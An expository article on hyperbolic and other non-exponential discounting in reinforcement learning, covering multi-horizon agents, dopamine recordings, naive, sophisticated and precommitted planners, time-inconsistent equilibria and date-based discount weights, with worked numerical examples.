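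The hyperbolic agent had the advantage of knowing the correct distribution of hazards. When Fedus and colleagues gave it the wrong k, its error was 0.493 for twice the true value, 0.814 for half and 1.281 for four times. Two of these three errors are larger than the best exponential agent's 0.566, although they conclude that the hyperbolic agent is more reliable than exponential discounting. When they drew the hazard from a uniform distribution with the same mean, the hyperbolic agent's error was 0.235, against 0.266 for the exponential agent with γ = 0.975. That agent had the advantage of a well-chosen γ, however, and with γ = 0.99 the error was 4.029. A designer who doesn't know the hazard would gain more from hyperbolic discounting than one who does.

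No real agent can learn infinitely many values, and learning becomes unstable as γ approaches 1, so the designers have to choose a largest γ. With k = 0.05, discount factors above 0.999 carry about 2 per cent of the hyperbola's weight, and those above 0.99 carry about 18 per cent. In Pathworld, the error was 0.002 when the largest γ was 0.999, 0.233 when it was 0.99 and 2.281 when it was 0.9.

In Pathworld the agent makes only one decision, so the environment can't show whether it would keep to a plan, and it doesn't matter which policy each head evaluates.

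### Atari games

Fedus and colleagues then added the method to Rainbow, a strong agent for Atari video games at the time. The hyperbolic agent improved on Rainbow in 14 of 19 randomly selected games, sometimes by a large margin. But it differed from Rainbow both in choosing its actions by hyperbolic values and in learning values for many discount factors at once. To separate the effects of these two changes, they built another agent that learned the same set of values but chose its actions by the one with the largest γ. This agent did about as well as the hyperbolic one.

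Most of the improvement therefore came from learning many horizons, not from acting on a hyperbolic curve. Fedus and colleagues describe the extra heads as an auxiliary task, which a network learns alongside its main task to improve the layers that both use. Predicting rewards over short and long horizons makes the shared layers represent more of what is happening in the game.

On the full set of 60 games, the agent that acted on a single γ scored higher than Rainbow in 39, lower in 18 and the same in 3. In Seaquest the average score rose from about 11,800 to 65,000, but in Private Eye it fell from about 21,600 to 900. Each game had only three training runs, so differences in single games may be partly luck. The extra heads also worked badly with the Rainbow component that replays the most surprising experiences more often.

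The Atari result provides little evidence about whether hyperbolic discounting itself is useful. Fedus and colleagues expected it to help when the hazard is uncertain and the agent must choose between small early rewards and large late ones. The only hazard they mention in these games is that the console sometimes repeats the previous action instead of taking the one the agent chose.

The agent's discounting may also not have been very hyperbolic. The settings listed for the multi-horizon Atari agents are ten discount factors, a largest γ of 0.99 and k = 0.01. A true hyperbola with that k has 63 per cent of its weight on factors above 0.99. If the hyperbolic agent used the same settings, it left out all of that weight, which is the most patient part of the mixture. Moghimi, Coache and Ku (2026) also point out in *Decoupling Time and Risk* that the agent is time-inconsistent, because it restarts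 its discount curve at every step.

### Dopamine neurons with different horizons

Temporal-difference learning is also used to model the brain. Each update compares the old estimate with the reward received plus the discounted estimate for the next state. The difference is the reward prediction error, and the activity of midbrain dopamine neurons closely resembles it. In the standard model, all of these neurons signal the same error, computed with the same γ.

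In *Multi-timescale reinforcement learning in the brain*, Masset, Tano and colleagues (2025) recorded dopamine neurons in mice performing two tasks and found that different neurons discounted at different rates. If a neuron has a γ of 0.5 per second, its response to a cue should halve with each additional second before the reward, whereas with a γ of 0.9 the response should fall by only a tenth. A neuron's estimated discount factor in one task was correlated with its factor in the other, which suggests that the rate is a property of the cell and not just of the task. In an article by Harvard's Department of Molecular and Cellular Biology, Masset says that researchers had previously regarded this variability as noise.

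Later work cites a related study in the same issue of *Nature*, *A multidimensional distributional map of future reward in dopamine neurons* (Sousa, Bujalski and colleagues, 2025), as further evidence of different discount rates. In rats, Mohebi and colleagues (2024), in *Dopamine transients follow a striatal gradient of reward time horizons*, found that dopamine signals varied across the striatum, a region deep in the brain. From its ventral to its dorsolateral part, the signals discounted future rewards more and more steeply and reflected rewards over a shorter stretch of the past. This resembles the 2009 model, which assumed that separate circuits in the striatum learn with separate discount factors.

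Masset and colleagues think the variety of neurons may underlie the non-exponential discounting seen in humans and animals. An animal that averaged all these values to make choices would discount non-exponentially. The recordings don't show that animals do this, and a brain could instead use whichever horizon suits the task.

Learning values at several horizons is useful even if the agent never averages them. A single value doesn't separate the size of a reward from its delay, which is why a state worth 6 was ambiguous in the three-step example. Two values can separate them. Suppose the heads with γ = 0.5 and γ = 0.99 give a state values of 1.25 and 9.70, and the agent knows that one reward is coming. The ratio of the values, 0.129, depends only on the delay and corresponds to three steps, so the reward is 1.25/0.5³ = 10 units. With more discount factors, an agent can reconstruct a series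 of rewards and apply any discount curve to it.

Masset and colleagues tested this with a simulated agent on a track of 15 states, with one reward that varied in position and size. A neural network received the agent's learned values and had to report either the reward's delay or its hyperbolic value. It could do both accurately with several discount factors, but not with one. It could also report the delay when the agent had met the reward only a few times, because incomplete learning lowers all the values by about the same proportion and leaves their ratios nearly unchanged.

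In another simulation, the agent had to find two guaranteed rewards of 1 in a maze where every other state gave a random reward between −0.5 and 0.5. At the first fork the relevant reward was far away, and only a far-sighted agent could detect it. At the second it was close, and a short-sighted agent did better because it ignored the random rewards further on. The best γ thus depended on the agent's position, even though the goal stayed the same. With little experience to learn from, the agent made the best choice 83 per cent of the time with one discount factor and 94 per cent with two.

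### Learning which horizon to use

Masset later built an agent on this principle with Manoosh Samiei and Doina Precup, in *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning*. It learns values for ten discount factors between 0.5 and 1, whose effective horizons range from 2 steps to infinity. A small network called a gate takes the current state as input and gives each of the ten values a positive weight. The agent acts on the weighted sum, with occasional random actions. It learns the weights from experience, whereas the agent of Fedus and colleagues used weights that came from a formula and were the same in every state.

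Samiei, Precup and Masset use Expected SARSA, a form of temporal-difference learning whose update averages over the actions the agent's actual policy might take next. All ten sets of values therefore evaluate that same policy.

The agent faced three tasks in a row in small grid worlds, with 4,000 episodes of each. First it had to collect 40 scattered rewards, then reach a distant goal while avoiding lava, and finally collect a few small rewards and a jackpot that disappeared after a time limit. Agents with a single γ did best with horizons of 16 to 32 steps on the first task, 32 to 512 on the second and about 128 on the third. The best horizon also depended on the layout, doubling from 16 to 32 steps when the first task's rewards were more widely scattered.

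The agent with the gate adapted to every new task and ended with a return of 36 to 40 out of a possible 40, comparable to the best single γ for each task. On the first two tasks, the gate mostly favoured discount factors that also did well alone. On the third, it gave high weights to poor discount factors in about half of the runs. The agent still collected the jackpot in every run, including some where an agent with only the favoured γ would have missed it, but it often left the small rewards behind. Samiei and colleagues note that the results varied between runs, and they have not yet compared the method with other ways of adapting a discount factor. The agent also stores a separate value for every position in the grid, which would be impossible in an Atari game.

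This agent uses many horizons, but its preferences need not be non-exponential. The gate learns to make the weighted sum satisfy a Bellman equation with γ = 1, so the sum is meant to estimate the total undiscounted reward ahead. If the gate learned this perfectly, the agent would choose the 16 units over the 10 on every day. The agent might still reverse its preferences where its estimates are poor, because the weights change from state to state, but the cause would be imperfect learning rather than the discount function its designers chose.

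## What does an agent do if it will later abandon its own plan?

An agent whose discount curve depends on delay and isn't exponential will sometimes drop a plan when the time comes to carry it out, whether it averages many discount factors or applies the curve directly. How badly this turns out depends on whether the agent can predict its later choices and whether it can bind itself. A naive agent wrongly expects to keep its plan. A sophisticated agent correctly predicts its later choices and plans around them. A precommitted agent binds itself to its first plan.

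### One film in four weeks

O'Donoghue and Rabin (1999), in *Doing It Now or Later*, imagine a person with a coupon for one film, valid on any of the next four Saturdays. The films are worth 3, 5, 8 and 13, in order. She counts today's film in full and any later film at half its value, which is quasi-hyperbolic discounting with β = 0.5 and γ = 1. The table shows what each film is worth to her on each Saturday.

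| Saturday | Film worth 3 | Film worth 5 | Film worth 8 | Film worth 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3 | 2.5 | 4 | 6.5 |
| Second | – | 5 | 4 | 6.5 |
| Third | – | – | 8 | 6.5 |
| Fourth | – | – | – | 13 |

The precommitted agent picks the highest value in the top row, binds itself to the last film and gets 13.

The naive agent makes the same plan on the first Saturday and keeps it on the second, when the last film is worth 6.5 to it and that day's film is worth 5. On the third Saturday it watches the film worth 8, because the last film is still worth only 6.5 to it.

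The sophisticated agent reasons backward. It knows that on the third Saturday it would take the film worth 8. On the second Saturday, that film would be worth only 4 to it, so it would take the film worth 5 instead of waiting. On the first Saturday, waiting would therefore get it the film worth 5, which is worth 2.5 to it now, so it uses the coupon at once on the film worth 3.

The sophisticated agent does worse than the naive one, even judged by its impatient preferences on the first Saturday. On that day, the naive agent's film, worth 8, is discounted to 4, while the film the sophisticated agent sees is worth 3. O'Donoghue and Rabin compare this to a prisoner's dilemma with a known number of rounds. Players who expect defection in the last round have no reason to cooperate in the round before, and the same reasoning carries back to the first round.

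On the first Saturday, the sophisticated agent would give up to 3.5 units to commit itself to seeing the last film. The naive agent would give up nothing, because it expects to see that film anyway.

Many people probably fall between the two. O'Donoghue and Rabin take alcohol clinics and savings clubs as signs of foresight, since a naive person would have no use for them. But people also repeatedly fail to quit smoking while predicting that they will manage it tomorrow. Suppose the film-goer knows that she will be biased towards the present but underestimates how much. If she thinks her later β will be 0.6, she expects to give in on the third Saturday, and she sees the film worth 3. If she thinks it will be 0.63, which is less accurate, she expects to hold out, and she sees the film worth 8.

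### When foresight helps

Foresight has the opposite effect when the immediate part of a choice is unpleasant. In another of O'Donoghue and Rabin's examples, the same person must write a report on one of the four Saturdays and miss that day's film. The report is worth the same whenever she writes it, so she only wants to miss as little as possible.

A naive agent puts the report off on the first Saturday because missing that day's film, worth 3, seems worse than missing next week's, which is worth 5 but counts as only 2.5 today. It puts the report off again on the next two Saturdays, when it compares 5 with 4 and then 8 with 6.5. It ends up missing the film worth 13.

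The sophisticated agent knows that on the third Saturday it would put the report off until the fourth. On the second Saturday it therefore compares a cost of 5 for writing the report now with a cost of 6.5 for leaving it until the fourth, and writes it. Knowing this, it can safely wait a week on the first Saturday. A precommitted agent would also pick the second Saturday, since 2.5 is the lowest cost as seen from the first, so the ability to precommit would not change the agent's choice in this example.

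Even a weak bias towards the present can do great harm over many weeks. The next table shows what each agent ends up with when β = 0.9 and a reward or chore starts at 1 and grows by 10 per cent a week over thirty weeks.

| Agent | Reward it collects | Cost of the chore |
|---|---|---|
| Precommitted | 15.9 | 1.1 |
| Naive | 14.4 | 15.9 |
| Sophisticated | 1 | 1.1 |

Next week's reward is always worth 0.9 × 1.1 = 0.99 times today's, so the sophisticated agent, reasoning backward from the end, takes the reward in the first week. The naive agent compares today's reward with the last one and waits until the week before the end. Because of the same 1 per cent difference, the naive agent puts off the chore by one more week, 29 times in a row. O'Donoghue and Rabin prove more generally that when rewards and costs have an upper limit, a small bias can severely harm sophisticated agents only if the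 rewards are immediate, and naive agents only if the costs are immediate.

Foresight can also make an agent act too early. Suppose an agent can write a paper on Friday, Saturday or Sunday night. The paper brings a later reward of 12 if written on Friday and 18 if written on Saturday or Sunday, but the agent misses that night's sports broadcast, worth 3 on Friday, 8 on Saturday and 13 on Sunday. With β = 0.5, the agent on Friday would most like to write on Saturday, which it values at 5. But it foresees that on Saturday it would put the work off until Sunday, which it values at only 2.5 on Friday. So it writes on Friday, which it values at 3. An agent with no bias would write on Saturday.

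The economist David Freeman found that an extra opportunity can change what both kinds of agent do even if neither uses it. In the film examples, if the cinema closes on the second Saturday, the sophisticated agent with the coupon waits for the film worth 8, because on the first Saturday it values that film at 4 and the current one at 3. If the cinema is open on the second Saturday, the agent gets 3 instead of 8, although it doesn't go that day. A naive agent with a report to write would do it on the first Saturday if the second weren't available, because it would lose 3 by missing that day's film and counts missing the later film worth 8 as a loss of 4. If the second Saturday is available, it ends up writing the report on the fourth.

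### Working backwards

The sophisticated agent's method applies to any problem with a fixed number of dates. *General Optimal Stopping without Time Consistency* (Jin and Yang, 2026) describes it for an agent that must choose when to stop. The agent must stop on the last date. On the date before, it compares stopping now with stopping on the last date, using that day's preferences. On each earlier date, it compares stopping now with what it has already worked out it would do if it continued.

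The result is what game theory calls an equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player would gain by changing only its own choice. Here the players are the agent at successive times, as in the model by Gan and colleagues. In the film example, the equilibrium is to use the coupon on the current Saturday, whichever one that is. Because the person would use it next week if she waited, she does best to use it today.

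An equilibrium is stable but not necessarily good. If the players on the four Saturdays could choose together on the first Saturday, they would all prefer either the film worth 8 or the film worth 13 to the film worth 3.

According to Jin and Yang, the economist Robert Pollak proposed solving Strotz's problem of spending a fixed stock by working backwards, and suggested dividing time into ever finer steps to get a solution for continuous time. Peleg and Yaari then proposed the equilibrium. Jin and Yang write that nobody has shown that the answer is the same however time is divided, and that no definition of the solution is widely accepted when there are infinitely many dates.

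### When there is no last date

In the thirty-week chore, the problem is that moving the deadline by a week changes what the agent does today, even though the deadline is more than half a year away. The agent must do the chore in week 30, so it would wait in week 29, do it in week 28, and wait in week 27. It would do the chore in any even week, so it waits in week 1 and does the chore in week 2. If the deadline were in week 31, the agent would do the chore in any odd week, so it would do it in week 1.

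With no deadline, there is no final week to work backwards from, and doing the chore only in even weeks or only in odd weeks are both equilibria. If the agent expects to do the chore in any even week, it is right to wait in odd weeks and act in even ones, and the same holds with odd and even swapped. Two identical agents could therefore behave differently without either miscalculating.

Krusell and Smith (2003), in *Consumption-Savings Decisions with Quasi-Geometric Discounting*, found the same problem on a larger scale. Their consumer lives forever, discounts quasi-hyperbolically and decides in each period how much of her wealth to save. Even when her saving can depend only on her current wealth, there are infinitely many equilibrium saving rules, which lead to different levels of wealth in the long run. With β = 0.7, γ = 0.9 and a constant interest rate between about 16 and 59 per cent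 per period, any level of wealth can be one she maintains indefinitely. For an exponential consumer with γ = 0.9, this is true only at an interest rate of 11 per cent.

These rules work because the consumer disagrees with her later selves. Each rule is a staircase in which she saves the same round amount at every level of wealth within a range, and a higher amount in the next range up. If she saves slightly more than the round amount, she will just spend the extra in the next period, which isn't worth the sacrifice now. If she saves slightly less, her saving will drop a whole step in the next period. She won't mind then, because the rule makes her indifferent between the two steps at the exact edge. But she minds now, because she doesn't yet apply the penalty β between the next period and the one after, and so wants her next self to save more. She keeps saving to avoid the drop. An exponential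 consumer would agree with her next self about the drop, so it wouldn't deter her from saving less.

Benthall and Lujan note that having more than one equilibrium complicates both theory and computation. It also matters for Ainslie's personal rules. If the agent faces the same temptation a known number of times, it reasons backwards from the last one and gives in every time. If there is no last time, following the rule "wait as long as I have always waited" can be an equilibrium, and so can always giving in.

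### Teaching a learner to find an equilibrium

An agent that learns from experience may not find an equilibrium even in a simple problem. Suppose it has a chore that costs 6 on the day it does it, and each day it leaves the chore undone costs 2. Let β = 0.5 and γ = 1. If its policy is to do the chore right away, it will do it tomorrow if it waits today. Waiting then costs 2 + 0.5 × 6 = 5, which is less than 6, so it should wait. If its policy is never to do the chore, the daily costs add up without limit, so it should do it today. An algorithm that repeatedly evaluates its policy and then improves it would alternate between these two policies.

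The equilibrium is to do the chore with probability one half each day. The expected cost from tomorrow on is then 8, so waiting costs 2 + 0.5 × 8 = 6, the same as doing it now. For this reason, researchers often look for equilibria among randomized policies. *Relaxed Equilibria for Time-Inconsistent Markov Decision Processes* (2023) takes this approach. *Time-Inconsistent MDPs with Entropy Regularization* (2026) adds a bonus for keeping choices random, and studies when equilibria exist and how repeated evaluation and improvement can reach them.

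Other methods apply the backward calculation to learned estimates. In *A Subgame Perfect Equilibrium Reinforcement Learning Approach to Time-inconsistent Problems* (2021), the agent keeps separate estimates for each date from which it might evaluate the future. It trains the estimates for one step on the action its policy would take at the next step, so it never assumes that it will follow a plan it would later abandon.

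Ko and Huh's simulation method does this without learned values. At each decision, it restarts the discount curve and picks the best action, assuming that an already trained policy will make all later choices. The calculation is meant to find the best plan if the weights are date-based, or an equilibrium if they are delay-based. Ko and Huh prove that the result stays close to the exact solution if the trained policy was already nearly right and the simulations are accurate enough.

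### Learning to bind oneself

Rachlin and Green's pigeons learned to remove the option of a small meal, and an artificial agent can learn to do the same without an explicit model of its later selves. Kurth-Nelson and Redish reported in 2010 that their agent, made of many µAgents, could learn to precommit, whereas most other models of hyperbolic discounting could not.

The agent that averages γ = 0.5 and γ = 0.99 shows why. Suppose on day 0 it can either keep both of its usual options, 10 units on day 10 and 16 on day 13, or keep only the 16. If it keeps both, it will take the 10. When each discount factor's values describe what the agent will actually do, keeping both options is worth 4.53 on day 0 and keeping only the 16 is worth 7.02, so the agent keeps only the 16. To make this choice, it needs only enough experience to learn how each option usually ends.

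If the agent instead calculates each discount factor's values by assuming it will make the best choice for that factor, keeping both options seems to be worth 7.03 and removing one seems to offer no gain. The agent therefore behaves like the naive film-goer.

A model that applies a hyperbolic discount to the value of the next state also fails to precommit. With k = 0.25, on day 0 it would value the 16 units at 2.61 instead of 3.76. That is less than the 2.86 it assigns to keeping both options, so it would keep both.

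### Weights that stay with the dates

A designer can also give the agent the precommitted solution directly, by using date-based weights. Schultheis, Rothkopf and Koeppl (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting*, worked this out for continuous time. Their agent's values and its best policy depend on the time as well as on the state. Moghimi and colleagues give the version for separate time steps:

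Q_t(s, a) = r(s, a) + [d(t+1)/d(t)] · max Q_{t+1}(s′, a′)

This is the Bellman equation with a multiplier that changes with the date. If the agent starts on day 0 with k = 0.25, the multipliers for the three days after day 10 are 0.933, 0.938 and 0.941. Multiplied together, they make the 16 units worth 13.2 on day 10, so the agent waits for them, as it planned.

Under hyperbolic discounting, the per-step multiplier approaches 1 as the delay grows, so the usual guarantee that learning converges fails. Moghimi and colleagues therefore either assume a known end date or cap the multiplier below 1, and the agent discounts exponentially once the multiplier reaches the cap.

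Moghimi and colleagues also adapt the method of Fedus and colleagues, in which the agent learns values for many discount factors. In their version, each factor's weight changes with time in proportion to γ^t. For the agent with γ = 0.5 and γ = 0.99, the weight on γ = 0.5 falls from 50 per cent on day 0 to 0.1 per cent on day 10. On day 10 the agent values the two rewards at 10.0 and 15.5, so it waits. Sozou's agent shifts its weights in the same way when it updates its beliefs after ten safe days. Moghimi and colleagues also train the values for all the discount factors on the action that the whole agent would take next, so the values describe a single policy.

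### Fifty Atari games

Moghimi and colleagues compared this agent with one whose curve restarts at every step, as in Fedus and colleagues' work. They tested both on 50 Atari games, after leaving out five especially hard ones. They trained three times per game, for 40 million frames each time, a fifth of the usual amount. The agent with date-based weights did better in 39 of the 50 games, with a mean gain of 39.9 per cent and a median gain of 18.1 per cent.

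The new agent also receives the time step as an input, which could help it for reasons unrelated to discounting. The comparison therefore includes a control agent that receives the time step but still restarts its discount curve. It also includes two exponential agents that don't receive the time step.

| Rival agent | Receives the time | Games in which the date-based agent did better | Median gain |
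|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperbolic, curve restarts | No | 39 | 18.1% |
| Hyperbolic, curve restarts | Yes | 33 | 8.0% |
| Exponential, γ = 0.99 | No | 40 | 51.3% |
| Many horizons, acts on the largest γ | No | 36 | 17.0% |

The mean gain falls from 39.9 to 15.7 per cent when measured against the control that has access to the time. That access therefore seems to account for much of the advantage, but not all.

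Moghimi and colleagues attribute the rest to time consistency, but greater patience could also explain it. With their setting of k = 0.05, a hyperbolic agent that restarts its discount curve at each step always multiplies the next step's reward by 0.95. With date-based weights, the multiplier rises from 0.95 to 0.998 by step 500, so the agent is much more far-sighted for most of a long game. The games were scored by total reward, which favours far-sighted agents. The agent that acts on its largest γ is also far-sighted, but it has no access to the time. The comparison lacks a far-sighted agent with access to the time, which would have separated the two explanations.

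The results are even less informative about whether the agent would keep to a tempting plan, since few Atari games offer a choice between a small reward soon and a large one later. A better test would use the choices from the experiments with pigeons and people.

### Can a fixed policy change its mind?

A policy that doesn't depend on the date is called stationary. Moghimi and colleagues claim that a stationary policy cannot show preference reversals, and they credit the point to Schultheis and colleagues. Their example of a reversal is an agent that chooses $1 now over $1.10 a step later, but would choose the $1.10 if the two payments were 365 and 366 steps away.

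If we treat this as a reversal across delays, a stationary policy can produce it, provided the agent's state includes how far away each payment is. The two choices then occur in different states, so the agent can follow a single fixed rule of taking the $1 when it is due now and signing up for the $1.10 when both payments are a year away.

An agent can reverse its preferences over time while following the same stationary policy throughout. It may choose a later payment over an earlier one when both are far away, then switch to the earlier one when it falls due, because its state has changed from "a year away" to "now". An agent that weights rewards by date never reverses its preferences over time, but its policy does depend on the date.

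Moghimi and colleagues need a policy that can treat the same situation differently on different dates, which a stationary policy can't do. An agent with date-based weights and k = 0.25, offered 10 units now or 16 units in three days, takes the 10 on day 0 and waits for the 16 on day 10. A stationary policy must make the same choice on both days. The preferences of the agent with date-based weights haven't reversed, though, because it planned both choices on day 0.

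The same confusion affects their experiment with a simulated investor, who can pay for one goal halfway through a 30-period problem and for another, twice as valuable, at the end. The hyperbolic investor paid for the early goal in 43.8 per cent of runs, against 27.5 per cent for an exponential investor with γ = 0.99. This shows that the hyperbolic investor is more impatient, but Moghimi and colleagues call it a preference reversal. The hyperbolic investor weights period 30 at 0.7 times period 15, and an exponential investor with γ = 0.977 would do the same and make the same choices. An exponential curve would fail only if it had to match the hyperbolic investor in problems of several lengths.

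### What if the agent could rewrite itself?

*An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences* warns that an agent with such preferences can't rely on its later self to carry out its plans. But unlike the film-goer, an agent that foresees this and can change its own program can remove the problem by editing its discounting.

It would not choose to become an exponential discounter, although that would also make it consistent, because any exponential curve would lead to some choices that are worse by its present curve. Suppose the agent with k = 0.25 rewrites itself on day 0 to discount exponentially with γ = 0.9. The new version would wait three days for 16 units rather than take 10 now, but by the present curve the 10 units are worth more, at 10 to 9.14. With γ = 0.8, the new version would take 10 units on day 10 rather than 16 on day 13, although the 16 units are worth more by the present curve.

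An agent that can rewrite itself can avoid abandoning its plan later by keeping its present discount curve but always measuring delays from the date of the rewrite. Lattimore and Hutter's condition for time consistency then holds, so the new version has no reason to rewrite itself again.

If this agent chooses every ten days between 10 units now and 16 units in three days, it takes the 10 on day 0 and waits for the 16 every time after that. In Ainslie's series of three choices, this plan of giving in only the first time is worth 16.13. An ordinary hyperbolic agent likes that plan best but can't carry it out. An observer who arrived after day 0 would see a patient agent that became steadily more patient with age.

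If the agent only binds itself to the 16 units, on day 10 it would still give up as much as 0.86 units to escape. After a rewrite, the agent would give up nothing, because it agrees with the plan. It can also still respond to news, such as the payer's bankruptcy, because it hasn't removed any options.

A naive agent would not bother to rewrite itself, since it expects to keep its plans. The effect of a rewrite also depends on when the agent can make it. If the film-goer could fix her weights on the first Saturday, she would see the film worth 13. If she could fix them only on the third Saturday, she would still see the film worth 8, because by then she prefers it.

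## Is an agent trained with one fixed exponential discount immune?

Exponential discounting keeps an agent's rankings fixed because restarting the clock multiplies all its weights by the same number. That proof concerns an agent that values every option correctly and acts on those values. Most reinforcement learning agents train with a single γ, but this makes them immune to reversals only under further conditions:

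- The agent uses the same γ at every decision.
- It has one reward, and the same γ applies to all of it.
- Its state shows everything that affects what happens next.
- Its policy can choose an action in each state without changing its choice in any other.
- Its goal is the highest expected discounted sum.
- It has found the policy that achieves this goal exactly.

If all six hold, one policy is best in every state. *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem* (Naik, Shariff and colleagues, 2019) credits this result to Bellman and Dreyfus (1959). It means that on day 10 the agent will still find best what it planned on day 0 to do that day.

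Practical training methods often break one or more of these conditions. Depending on which one is broken, the agent may reverse its preferences over time, merely make mistakes, or be trained by updates that don't optimize any fixed objective.

### A discount factor that changes

Designers sometimes raise γ during training because learning is steadier when γ is low. In *How to Discount Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2015), an agent learning to play video games updated its discount factor every 250,000 steps with the formula

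γ_new = 1 − 0.98 · (1 − γ_old)

Each update moves γ 2 per cent of the remaining way to 1. The runs lasted 20 million steps, or 80 updates, so an agent that finished at 0.99 must have started near 0.95. Agents on this schedule learned faster than agents that used 0.99 throughout in four of five games, and about equally fast in the fifth.

*Optimizing the Long-Term Behaviour of Deep Reinforcement Learning for Pushing and Grasping* (2022) describes a more extreme schedule, which starts at γ = 0 and reaches the final value after 10,000 iterations. A new network's value estimates are random and may be far too high. With γ = 0 the agent learns only from immediate rewards, so these estimates can't distort its early training.

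A second learning process can also adjust γ while the agent trains. Moghimi and colleagues cite Xu and colleagues (2018) as an example of work on adaptive discount factors. According to *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning*, methods that learn γ this way still use a single exponential horizon at any one time.

In earlier examples, an agent whose γ fell from 0.9 to 0.8 abandoned its plan to wait. If γ instead rises from 0.8 to 0.9 between day 0 and day 10, the agent plans to take 10 units on day 10 but then waits for 16 units on day 13. This is also a true reversal over time, but towards patience. If the agent could foresee on day 0 that γ would change, it would give up as much as 0.19 units that day to prevent it.

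Training schedules seldom cause such a reversal within one episode. The 2015 formula would take 16 updates, or 4 million steps, to raise γ from 0.8 past the switching point of about 0.855. Only an episode in progress at the sixteenth update could include the reversal. Once training ends and γ stops changing, the reversal no longer occurs. If an agent keeps adjusting γ while it is in use, γ could cross the switching point many times.

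A discount factor can vary without causing reversals. Benthall and Lujan describe work by Stachurski and Zhang in which the factor depends on the agent's state. The Bellman equation still gives the best policy, provided the factor is below 1 on average in the long run. For example, an agent might multiply future reward by 1.05 in one state and by 0.85 in the next, a combined factor of about 0.89. Because the agent knows in advance which factor belongs to which state, its plans already account for the variation.

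### Separate discounts for separate rewards

Some agents receive more than one stream of reward. Burda and colleagues (2018) trained a game-playing agent on the game's score and on a bonus for reaching unfamiliar situations, and gave the two streams different discount factors. The agent adds the two discounted sums and chooses the action with the highest total.

Suppose the 10 units on day 10 are a bonus, discounted with γ = 0.7, and the 16 units on day 13 are game score, discounted with γ = 0.85. The agent values them as follows.

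| Day of evaluation | 10 units of bonus | 16 units of score |
|---|---|---|
| Day 0 | 0.28 | 1.93 |
| Day 9 | 7.00 | 8.35 |
| Day 10 | 10.00 | 9.83 |

The agent plans to wait for the score and then takes the bonus, which is a real preference reversal. It would never reverse its preference between two bonuses or between two scores, because it discounts each stream exponentially. But it is doubtful whether this agent still has only one kind of reward, because the rate at which it trades bonus for score depends on the delay. A unit of score counts as much as a unit of bonus when both are immediate, but about seven times as much when both are ten days away.

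### Planning over a moving window

Some agents simulate a fixed number of steps ahead instead of learning long-term values. They take the first action of the best plan, then simulate again from their new state. Lattimore and Hutter pointed out that such agents are inconsistent over time.

Suppose a planner looks 12 days ahead without discounting and must choose between 10 units on day 10 and 16 units on day 13. On day 0 it can see only the 10 units, so it plans to take them. On day 1 it can also see the 16, so it plans to wait for them. The plan still changes if the planner uses a fixed γ of 0.9 inside the window. On day 0 it values the 10 units at 3.49 and the 16 at 0, and on day 1 it values them at 3.87 and 4.52.

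This is also a true reversal, because the weights depend on the delay and drop to zero after 12 days. If the undiscounted planner could foresee its change of mind, it would give up as much as 10 units on day 0 to commit itself to the smaller reward. On day 1 it would give up as much as 6 units to escape that commitment.

The planner can avoid the problem by adding an estimate of the value of rewards beyond the window. With γ = 0.9, the 16 units are worth 14.4 on day 12, one day before they arrive. Discounting this by twelve days gives 4.07 on day 0, the same as the full exponential value. If the estimates are exact, the length of the window makes no difference. If they are wrong, the agent may still change its choice as the window moves.

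### Goals other than the expected value

An agent that dislikes risk doesn't rank options by their average outcome alone. Moghimi and colleagues use several measures of risk, including one called entropic risk, which gives an uncertain total G the score

−(1/c) · ln E[e^(−cG)]

where a larger c makes the agent more cautious. A certain outcome scores its full value, and an uncertain one scores less than its average.

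In their example, an agent crosses a grid and chooses which of six cells to finish in. The third cell gives a reward of 40 or 10 with equal probability at step 5, and the fourth gives a certain reward of 20 at step 7. With γ = 0.8 and c = 0.5, the agent initially scores them at 4.65 and 4.19, so it heads for the third cell. After four moves, the rewards are one step and three steps away. If the agent recalculates from its new position, the scores are 9.39 and 10.24, and it turns towards the fourth cell.

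The agent's γ is the same throughout, but discounting shrinks the difference between the gamble's two outcomes as well as their average. The discounted outcomes differ by about 10 units at the start and by 24 after four moves. Entropic risk penalises large differences more than proportionally, so the gamble seems less risky to the agent at the start than after four moves. An agent that cared only about expected value would always value the third cell at nearly twice the fourth.

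The agent that Moghimi and colleagues propose keeps to its original plan because it still judges the total outcome from the start. To do this, it needs to know the time and keep a running record of the rewards it has received, which they call its stock. An agent that restarts its risk calculation at each step has a true reversal even with a fixed exponential discount.

### Mistakes that look like reversals

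Learned values are estimates, and errors in them can make an agent drop a plan. An agent with γ = 0.9 should wait for the 16 units, which are worth 11.66 on day 10. If it underestimates them by 15 per cent on that day but not on day 0, it will plan on day 0 to wait, then take the 10 on day 10. Its goal hasn't changed, because both choices aimed for the highest discounted sum with the same γ. More accurate learning would remove the disagreement between plan and choice, but a hyperbolic agent would still have one even if its values were perfectly accurate.

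An incomplete state can also mislead an observer. Suppose the 16 units arrive on day 13 in half of all episodes and on day 20 in the other half, and the agent learns the date only on day 10. On day 0, with γ = 0.9, the 16 units are worth 3.01 on average and the 10 units 3.49, so the agent prefers the 10 units. If it then learns on day 10 that the 16 units will arrive on day 13, it waits for them. This looks like a reversal to an observer who knew the date all along, but the agent changed its choice because it learned the date.

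If the agent never learns the date, it has to act the same way in both kinds of episode. It may do badly in one of them, but its ranking won't change as time passes. Cases are harder when the agent has to make the same choice in several states that it visits in one episode.

### When one action must serve two states

A neural network can't store a separate choice for every state. Its parameters affect its choices in many states, so training it to act better in one state can make it act worse in another. In the simplest case, the agent has to take the same action in two consecutive states. Action a gives a reward of 0 in the first state and 10 in the second, and action b gives 6 and then 5.

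With γ = 0.5, always choosing b is worth 6 + 0.5 × 5 = 8.5 in the first state, and always choosing a is worth 5. In the second state, always choosing a is worth 10 and always choosing b is worth 5. The agent's ranking of the two rules therefore flips between the first state and the second.

Discounting doesn't cause this. Without any discount, the values in the first state are 11 for b and 10 for a, and a is still better in the second state. No γ between 0 and 1 changes either ranking. If the agent could choose separately in each state, it would take b and then a, for a total of 11 at γ = 0.5. It would make the same plan from either state.

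The agent also isn't in conflict with itself by the forestalling test. In the first state it already prefers action a for the second state, so it would welcome a later switch to that action. It has to accept the worse action in one state to get the better one in the other, and which sacrifice is smaller depends on the state from which the two are compared.

Naik and colleagues see a deeper problem for agents that run continuously without restarting. Researchers usually call a policy optimal if no other policy has a higher discounted value in any state. Such a policy exists if the agent can choose its action separately in each state. Otherwise, each available policy is often better than the others in some states and worse in others, so there may be no best one.

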